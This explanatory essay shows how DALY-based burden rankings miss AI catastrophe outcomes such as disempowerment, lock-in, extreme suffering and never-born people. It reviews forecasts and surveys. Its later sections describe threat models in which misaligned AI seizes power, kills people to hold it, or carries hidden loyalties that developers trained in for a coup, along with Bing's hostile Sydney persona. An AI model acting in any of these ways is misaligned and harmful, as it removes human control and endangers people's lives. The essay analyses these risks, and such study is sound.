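# AI catastrophe outcomes that deaths and DALYs cannot represent

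## Deaths, DALYs and the AI outcomes they leave out

Public health researchers measure the harm from diseases and injuries mainly in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. An early death adds many DALYs at once, and a long illness adds a fraction of one each year. Because both are measured in the same unit, researchers can put malaria and depression in one table and say which is the larger problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) and other global health institutions use such tables. A burden-based ranking orders problems by the deaths or DALYs they cause.

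The method can be extended to catastrophes that have not happened by multiplying the toll an event would have by its probability. For some dangers associated with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as an engineered pandemic, this works about as well as the probability estimate does, since most of the harm would be deaths. It works badly for four other outcomes. Humanity might permanently lose control of its own affairs while hardly anyone dies. One set of values or rulers might become impossible to remove. Suffering might occur on a scale far beyond anything in history. A catastrophe might also prevent the births of all the people who would otherwise have lived after it. In each case, the problem comes from a particular rule in how researchers calculate DALYs, so this section explains the calculation first.

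### How a DALY is calculated

The DALY dates from 1993, when the World Bank published the first results of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a project that compared more than 100 diseases and injuries across eight regions of the world. The study has gone through many editions since, and the formula has become simpler along the way. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the current version:

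$$\text{DALY} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}$$

$$\text{YLL} = \text{deaths} \times \text{remaining life expectancy at the age of death}$$

$$\text{YLD} = \text{people living with the condition} \times \text{disability weight}$$

YLL stands for years of life lost and YLD for years lived with disability. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a bad cold. The remaining life expectancy comes from a reference life table, and global estimates use the same table for everyone. With local life expectancies, a death in a poor country would count for less than a death at the same age in a rich one. The disability weight ranges from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equal to death).

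Suppose that in one year tuberculosis kills 10 people in their early thirties in a district, while 200 others live with the disease all year. *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* (Mathers and Stevens, 2013) reproduces the life table from the 2010 edition of the GBD, which gives a person of that age 54 more years. Tuberculosis without HIV has a disability weight of 0.331. The deaths therefore contribute 10 × 54 = 540 years, the illness contributes 200 × 0.331 = 66.2, and the district's burden is about 606 DALYs. If the 200 patients had been ill for only 73 days, a fifth of a year, their illness would have contributed about 13 years.

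DALY totals depend a good deal on choices that measurement cannot settle. Mathers and Stevens calculated the years of life lost worldwide in 2011 from the same deaths under several sets of rules. The original rules, which discounted future years at 3% a year and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, yield 765 million years. The same life table without discounting or age weights yields 1,567 million. The WHO's own table, which assumes a life expectancy at birth of almost 92, yields 2,016 million. Both the GBD and the WHO have now dropped discounting and age weights from their burden estimates.

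Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimate the global burden in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs (uncertainty interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion), or roughly a third of a healthy year lost for each person alive. Ischaemic heart disease, the largest single non-communicable cause, accounts for 193 million and stroke for 157 million. All injuries, including those from war and violence, account for 316 million.

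### Where the disability weights come from

Counting deaths is conceptually easy, but deciding that a year with tuberculosis equals 0.331 of a lost year is harder. The GBD has set these disability weights in several ways. In the first edition, a panel of public health experts assigned them. In 1996, small groups of health professionals weighed extending the lives of healthy people against extending the lives of people with a given condition, a procedure that several critics called unethical.

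For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues started again and asked the public (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Interviewers questioned 13,902 adults in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered a web survey. The study covered 220 health states. In both surveys, the main question was which of two imaginary people was healthier, with each person's condition described in a few plain words. Each household respondent answered it for 15 random pairs.

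A statistical model (a probit regression on 379,492 answers) turned these choices into distances between health states. Two states lie far apart if nearly everyone picks the same one, such as mild hearing loss over severe epilepsy, and close together if respondents split evenly. These distances don't show how any state compares with death, so the researchers used a separate set of questions, in which respondents compared the health benefits of different programmes that save lives or prevent disease. If preventing ten cases of a lifelong condition does as much for health as preventing one immediate death at the same age, the condition has a weight of about 0.1.

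Acute schizophrenia has the highest disability weight, at 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. Most states are near the mild end of the scale. Of the 220 states, 58 have weights below 0.05, so it takes more than 20 years in one of them to equal one year lost to death.

The ordering of health states looks reliable. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh (0.75), even though the samples had very different levels of schooling. The evidence for how those states compare with death is much weaker. Only one of the four versions of the web survey included the anchoring questions, which covered only 30 states, and 93% of web respondents had higher education, compared with 1% of the Tanzanian sample. Salomon and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal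 outcomes. Expressing an AI outcome as a fraction of a death requires that kind of trade-off, which is the part of the scale with the least evidence.

### Health loss and welfare loss

The word "healthier" in the survey question was deliberate. The earliest GBD work defined burden as a loss of wellbeing, but Salomon and colleagues set out to measure only loss of health, for two main reasons.

One reason for DALY weights to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare is that health has a special standing in law and public policy. Most governments have ratified treaties that include a right to health, and 135 national constitutions mention health or a right to it. Wellbeing is much broader and depends on many things besides health. The other reason is comparability. The same injury can do far more damage to a person's life in a country without health or disability insurance, so a weight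 for welfare loss would differ from place to place. A weight for health loss is more likely to hold everywhere. The high correlations between surveys give this some support, although a narrow question may also make agreement easier.

The change of question probably moved some of the numbers a long way. Salomon and colleagues compared their weights with those in the WHO's previous update, for 2004:

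| Health state | WHO update for 2004 | GBD 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Nord, whose argument Mathers and Stevens report, thinks the weight for blindness is low because of the question's wording. Blind people are not ill in the everyday sense, so a respondent who would hate to lose their sight may still not call a blind person unhealthy. Salomon and colleagues accept that this could be part of the explanation. Experts on vision loss instead blamed the short descriptions. The WHO later revised several of the weights but still used them to measure health loss.

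The disability weights for drug dependence were surprisingly high, at 0.64 for heroin and other opioids. Salomon and colleagues suspect that moral disapproval influenced the answers because the descriptions mentioned drug use by name. They treat this as a bias, since such disapproval is a judgement about something other than health.

This is a defensible policy for ranking diseases, and probably a good one, but it causes problems when someone applies the unit to events whose harm lies mostly outside health.

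### Expected burden

The expected burden of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year, *p*, multiplied by the deaths or DALYs it would cause, *B*:

$$\text{expected burden} = p \times B$$

For an existing disease, *p* is 1 and the formula returns the ordinary DALY count, so a hypothetical catastrophe can be put in the same list as stroke. For example, an invented event might have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 100 million people, each of whom loses 50 years of life. It would cause 5 billion DALYs if it happened, more than the whole world's burden in 2023. Its expected burden is 5 million DALYs a year, about a thirtieth of the figure for stroke.

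If an event kills nobody and leaves everyone's health unchanged, *B* is zero, so the expected burden is also zero, even if the event is certain to happen.

### Four outcomes

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over the institutions and decisions that shape its future. AI systems might seize control, or people might hand over control of companies, armies and ministries one at a time until nobody can take it back. Either way, people could remain well fed and healthy.

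Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers governs the future and can no longer be corrected. The rulers may well be human. Past dictatorships have fallen to revolts, lost wars and the deaths of dictators, but a regime that leaves its policing and administration to AI might be much less vulnerable to these.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far. The victims could be humans, animals, or digital minds if such minds can suffer.

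Never-born people are those who would have existed had a catastrophe not happened. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from being born. A collapse that left few survivors would do both to a lesser degree.

These categories overlap. A dictatorship that nobody can remove also disempowers nearly everyone, and it might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

### Why existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

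Writers on AI catastrophe often use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers more than extinction, though many readers take it to mean only that. Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and shows why that reading is too narrow.

The simplest candidate definition is the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop supporting life, so the definition has to say *premature* extinction. It also shouldn't depend on the species itself, because it need not be a disaster if humans evolved into something else or gave way to successors with the same capacity for thought and feeling. With both changes, the definition becomes the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

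That still leaves out cases that look about as bad but in which humanity survives. Greaves lists three. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller humanity living at subsistence level, and it never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. In the third, a change in climate permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

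The remedy is to define the term by how much is lost. On the definition Greaves prefers, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where losing all of it means immediate, painless extinction. In symbols, leaving the condition of permanence aside, an event *C* qualifies if

$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha \, (E[V] - E_X[V])$$

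Here *V* is the value of the future, and *E*[*V*] is its expected value on present evidence. The subscripts mark what that expected value would be if *C* or immediate extinction (*X*) happened. The fraction α is a choice, and Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

The definition uses expected value because nobody watching a takeover could be sure that it was permanent. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling one day. Older definitions refer to the destruction of humanity's potential. If potential means the best future still possible, this dictatorship destroys none of it, since a good future remains possible. Expected value handles the case better. If the future is worth 100 before the takeover, 0 after extinction and 5 if the regime lasts, then a 1% chance of full recovery gives an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The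 takeover has destroyed 94% of the original value, enough to meet even the stricter threshold.

This definition uses extinction as its yardstick, and how bad extinction is depends on a dispute in ethics. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including that of additional people, so extinction is an immense loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, and it is much harder to explain why losing future generations would be bad. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction is bad will want a word for events such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, though they would need a different yardstick.

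Requiring permanence can also exclude temporary suffering on a vast scale. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss of value may be as large as in extinction. Greaves thinks it may still be sensible to leave such a case out, since it is unrealistic and the cases people actually worry about are lasting. It would still count as an s-risk, so existential catastrophes and s-risks overlap, but neither category contains the other.

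### Which rule drops which outcome

DALYs leave out disempowerment because it is not a state of health. Political disasters appear in GBD data when they kill. In the graphs of Hay and colleagues, the burden of injuries jumps in 1994, largely because of the genocide in Rwanda. A transfer of power that injured nobody would cause no such jump. If losing control made people depressed, the depression would count, at 0.406 DALYs for each year in a moderate episode, but the loss of control itself would add nothing to the total.

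Lock-in is difficult to represent in deaths and DALYs because of how GBD researchers record burden. They sort it by cause, age, sex, place and year. When someone dies, they count all the remaining years of that life in the year of death. They count illness year by year, as people live through it. (Before the 2010 edition, they counted the whole expected course of an illness in the year it began, but even that ended with the patient's recovery or death.) Lock-in is bad because it does not end, yet a regime that will last 5 years and one that will last 5,000 can produce the same figures in their first year. The list of causes consists of diseases and injuries, so it has no row for lock-in in any year.

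Extreme suffering meets a ceiling. The last step in the calculation of the weights uses a function that turns any number at all into one between 0 and 1, so no pattern of answers could have produced a weight above 1. Combining conditions does not help either. For a person with two conditions the GBD uses

$$DW_{1+2} = 1 - (1 - DW_1)(1 - DW_2)$$

and someone with both acute schizophrenia and severe multiple sclerosis, the two worst states in the study, would get a weight of about 0.93. Further afflictions bring the figure closer to 1 and never past it. A year of torture therefore cannot count for more than a year lost to death, although some scales used for quality-adjusted life years, the DALY's close relative, do allow values worse than death. The GBD also covers human populations only. The suffering of an animal or a digital mind adds nothing to the total, whereas Greaves's "value of the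 future" does include effects on beings that are not human.

DALYs leave out people who are never born because every term in the formula requires someone who has been alive. Years of life lost require a death, and years lived with disability require a living patient. Even stillbirths have been counted separately from DALYs, according to *Global report on preterm birth and stillbirth (6 of 7)* (2010). Removing discounting did not change this, since it only restored the full value of years that belonged to people who were born. Suppose that all of the roughly eight billion people now alive died at once and lost 50 years each. The toll would be 400 billion DALYs, about 140 times the 2023 burden, and the burden in every later year would be zero.

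## How much of the forecast AI risk involves few deaths

A burden-based ranking would lose little by ignoring the outcomes that deaths and DALYs leave out if those outcomes were very improbable. Few forecasters have estimated how probable they are compared with AI disasters that kill most people. Their estimates of the share of bad outcomes in which most people survive range from about a tenth to more than half. Larger surveys don't narrow this range, because their questions either combine extinction with disempowerment or cover only deaths.

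### Forecasts that separate death from other bad outcomes

The clearest separation of deaths from other bad outcomes comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback. In 2023 he published separate probabilities for several outcomes because people often confused his estimates of the chance of dying and the chance of a bad future. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period.

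The three figures overlap. His breakdown of them, in percentage points, comes to this:

| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Mass death without takeover, such as a more destructive war | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Other irreversible damage to the future | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

So 26 of the 46 points, or 57%, are for outcomes in which most people do not die. The 15 points in the third row cover a period of rapid technological change in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments. Christiano gave no separate figure for value lock-in or for extreme suffering.

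The 26 points include some outcomes with many deaths. A takeover that killed a third of humanity would count, and so might one that killed most people after the ten years were over. The numbers are also very rough. Christiano warned readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. One can safely conclude from them only that in 2023 he thought a ruined future with most people alive was about as likely as mass death.

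Christiano has since become more pessimistic. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He said the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the coming year was more like 10% than 1%.

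These newer figures cover only takeover. He was less exact about deaths. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived. But he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, which would be odd if he expected takeovers to kill few people, so he may no longer hold the 2023 split.

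Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, assigns a much smaller share of doom to futures in which humanity survives. On a podcast he put the probability of doom of any kind at about 12% and of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Survival therefore makes up at most a quarter of his doom estimate, and less if the estimate also includes extinction after 2050.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

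Christiano thought people would survive a takeover mainly because the AI systems in charge would care about them a little. Ryan Greenblatt developed this argument in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict badly with their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance that everyone would.

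An AI with no interest in human survival would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a faint preference for human survival could be enough for the AI to spare people. Such a preference might be left over from training, or the AI might be trading with another party that cares about humans, such as aliens.

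Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that at least this much motivation exists. If it does, he sees a 20% chance that it would fail to save people because the AI is impatient, is racing against rivals, or never acts on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motivation exists and suffices. The chance of survival rises a little because some AI systems might care a great deal about people and others might not want rapid growth. After these adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion has a 15% chance of causing extinction and kills about 30% of people in expectation.

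Two other causes add to the toll. AI systems might kill people in order to win power or keep it. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects this to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction. AI systems might also want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them, for its own sake, which adds perhaps another 4% chance of extinction. Altogether he gets a chance of extinction of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, so the expected share is

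$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 35\% \approx 51\%$$

Greenblatt uses "death" to include altering someone's mind without consent so drastically that they become an extremely different person. Mortality statistics would not record such cases, so a strict count of deaths would be somewhat lower.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. One reader of the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%, in which case industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone in most takeovers.

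John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, expects deaths to be either few or near total. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny remnant lives in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which no takeover happens. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. Counting only the last two groups as takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the 8% group, gives (29 + 4) / 37, which is also about 89%. If that is how he reached it, his estimate gives no weight to a takeover that kills less than 1% of people.

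Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. Faced with boiling oceans, they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that it would be a strange coincidence if an AI cared enough to spare people but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. He adds that defences such as armies and hospitals tend to hold until they fail completely. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

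The argument about resistance is better than the one about airliners, because the pattern of deaths in airliner crashes comes from physics. But resistance gives an AI a reason to kill only if it threatens the AI. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people, since they would have more trouble securing power without doing so. A system strong enough to ignore human resistance could leave people alive, and Levin's case against that outcome is weaker.

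Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should hardly affect what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible either way. The disagreement has a moderate effect on the death toll, which would be about 4 billion out of eight billion people on Greenblatt's numbers and 7 billion on Levin's. It has a much larger effect on the number of survivors without power, whom a death count omits. They would be about half of humanity on Greenblatt's numbers and about a tenth on Levin's.

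### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

The best-known large survey of AI researchers would carry more weight than these personal guesses if it had made the same distinctions, but it did not. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

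| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because a failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and large enough that the doubled median probably comes from the wording.

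In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The higher figures are unsurprising, because most people who attend such a meeting have already decided that the risk is worth devoting a career to.

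Other researchers have reused the 2023 wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and got a median answer of 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, so they are weak evidence about the risk itself.

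None of these answers yields a number of deaths. Write *e* for the probability of extinction and *d* for the probability of disempowerment that leaves survivors. The survey gives only their sum, *m* = *e* + *d*. Expected deaths in a population of *N* are

$$N \times (e + f \times d)$$

where *f* is the fraction of people who die in the course of the disempowerment. The survey contains neither *e* nor *f*. With eight billion people and the median answer of 5%, expected deaths could be anything from zero, if nobody dies in any of these futures, to 400 million, if all of them are extinctions. Using the mean of 16.2% raises the upper limit to about 1.3 billion.

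Respondents also have to decide for themselves what to include, because the 2023 wording counts disempowerment only if it is "similarly" severe. Whether they should count a comfortable life under AI rule depends on whether they think it would be about as bad as extinction. Because respondents may leave out some kinds of disempowerment, the merged figure is not an upper limit on its probability.

In comments from the 2026 summit, respondents interpreted disempowerment very differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and doubted that this would necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a loss of control as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even today.

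*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which it defines as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. The paper notes that disempowerment could coexist with survival and prosperity, but it doesn't estimate probabilities.

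People who quote the merged figure often leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the mean of 14.4% as an extinction risk. It also lists Christiano's 46% to show the range of expert opinion on extinction, though it notes that definitions of "doom" vary. Even Grace and colleagues report their results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Multiplying such a figure by the world's population to estimate expected deaths counts people who would survive disempowerment as dead.

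### Forecasts that count only deaths

Organisers of forecasting tournaments need questions that someone can later check, and deaths are easier to check than disempowerment. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from May and June 2026, counts an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

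Ten per cent of the present population is about 800 million people. A takeover that killed 500 million would fall short of the threshold, as would a permanent world dictatorship or any amount of suffering among people who stay alive. A steep fall in births would not count either, and deaths spread over several decades might not. But a pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if humanity recovered completely within a century. Because the definition is based on deaths, it suits a burden-based ranking fairly well but captures little of what such a ranking leaves out.

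The same survey included a separate question about politics. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are currently democracies, and the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Separate questions about deaths and political change are better than merged ones, but this forecast is at most indirect evidence about lock-in, because an authoritarian government that exists in 2040 may fall in 2050.

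Another 2026 project recognised non-fatal harm but again merged it with deaths. In *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if present trends continue. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The severity scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* puts authoritarian lock-in at the same top level as a million deaths. Lock-in is therefore included, but readers can't tell from the 10% figure whether the experts were thinking of deaths, financial losses or authoritarian rule.

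A 2023 experiment gives some idea of how much the choice of outcome might matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had strong forecasting records. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A prosperous humanity under permanent AI control would not count. By the end, the median sceptic put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%.

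The organisers also asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported wellbeing. The sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Their forecasts for this century had differed by more than a hundredfold, but those covered different outcomes, and the longer horizon probably explains much of the convergence. Although the sceptics thought a catastrophe this century very unlikely, they still expected AI to replace humans eventually as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

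Subtracting a death-based forecast from one that combines extinction and disempowerment does not give the non-fatal share, because the groups of forecasters differ too much. In an earlier tournament, whose results the institute released in 2023, domain experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median AI author gave 5% for extinction and disempowerment combined, so subtraction would give a non-fatal share of minus seven percentage points.

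### Criticism of the surveys

Some AI researchers think the merged question leads respondents toward alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that he doubted most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey asked respondents to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

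Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers several related criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest at the later questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers volunteering in large numbers.

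It is less convincing as an answer to Dietterich, who objected to the questions rather than the respondents. Grace points out that different versions of the question got similar medians, but all three versions in the table contain the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment, so comparing them cannot show the effect of that phrase. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other improbable events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but a median of 5% is too unreliable to use in a calculation without a wide range around it.

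A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

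This result is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is consistent with the 5% median. Someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. An open question about people's greatest worry also measures what comes to mind first, so it probably understates how many would take extinction seriously if asked about it.

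The written answers keep some distinctions that the merged question loses. Concentration of power was the main worry of 3.9% of respondents, slightly more than named existential risk, and another 1.0% named disempowerment. A further 4.0% worried about whether AI would stay aligned with human values and under human control. But Karanam's category of existential risk covers any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and its example is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction".

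## Loss of human control when health stays good

Most of the forecasts above concern AI systems that seize power. People could also lose control by gradually handing jobs and decisions over to AI, and this kind of disempowerment is the most likely to leave them healthy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how it might happen.

### How people could lose control gradually

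Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures provide much of what people want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run, so a society that neglects human needs for too long tends to break down. AI could remove this dependence, which they suggest may matter more than deliberate steering. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

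In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies compete to make what workers want to buy, so people would lose this influence if AI did the work and they no longer earned wages. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go under. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage. People who expect AI to take over a profession also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more reliant on AI. Wages may give little warning. In a simple model in the paper, they rise while automation is partial and collapse shortly before it is complete.

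People might still be rich, thanks to shares or a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where living standards hold up or improve while people's part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment may not last. In a 2025 essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

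Culture depends on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume most cultural content. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

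Even dictators need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would need its citizens even less. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

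Each of these losses makes the others worse. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fixing one loss can also worsen another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer depends on them. If the government also regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains more power over what they know.

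*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone, but their work expresses different values, human values could lose influence while humans still hold the jobs.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to seize power have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI that can do the helpers' work removes this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey one person. Developers could train hidden loyalties into AI that armies and ministries later adopt. A few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and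 use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

In a coup, a person or group keeps control while everyone else loses it. A coup might take days, whereas gradual disempowerment could take decades and have no identifiable culprit. Both depend on rulers no longer needing the cooperation of the people they govern. Gradual automation of the police and army would also make a coup easier, so gradual disempowerment could lead to one.

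### Would people let it happen?

The obvious objection to the gradual version is that people would resist. Petr Jedlička develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of control but neglect feedback that would slow or reverse it. Jedlička also argues that they treat technology as the force that drives history and the public as onlookers.

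There is some historical precedent for workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Some might protect jobs or restrict AI much more than others.

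People who expect AI to take over might also act before the technology arrives and change how it develops. Bank customers can similarly affect what happens when they expect a bank to fail, because withdrawing their money can make it fail. Jedlička calls such an early reaction to AI a "social singularity", and it could prevent the outcome people feared.

The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is partly unfair. They discuss whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate, and they propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions. They argue that companies and countries would gain by evading limits on AI, so limits would mostly delay the loss of control. Automated surveillance could also stop protests before they grew. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, that failed revolts can strengthen the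 existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

The critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human power look less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The historical cases are weak evidence on whether it would, because governments in 1811 still needed the protesters' labour.

### What happens to the DALY score

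If gradual disempowerment were complete but people lived as long and as healthily as they did in 2023, the yearly burden would still be 2.80 billion DALYs, so the catastrophe would add none.

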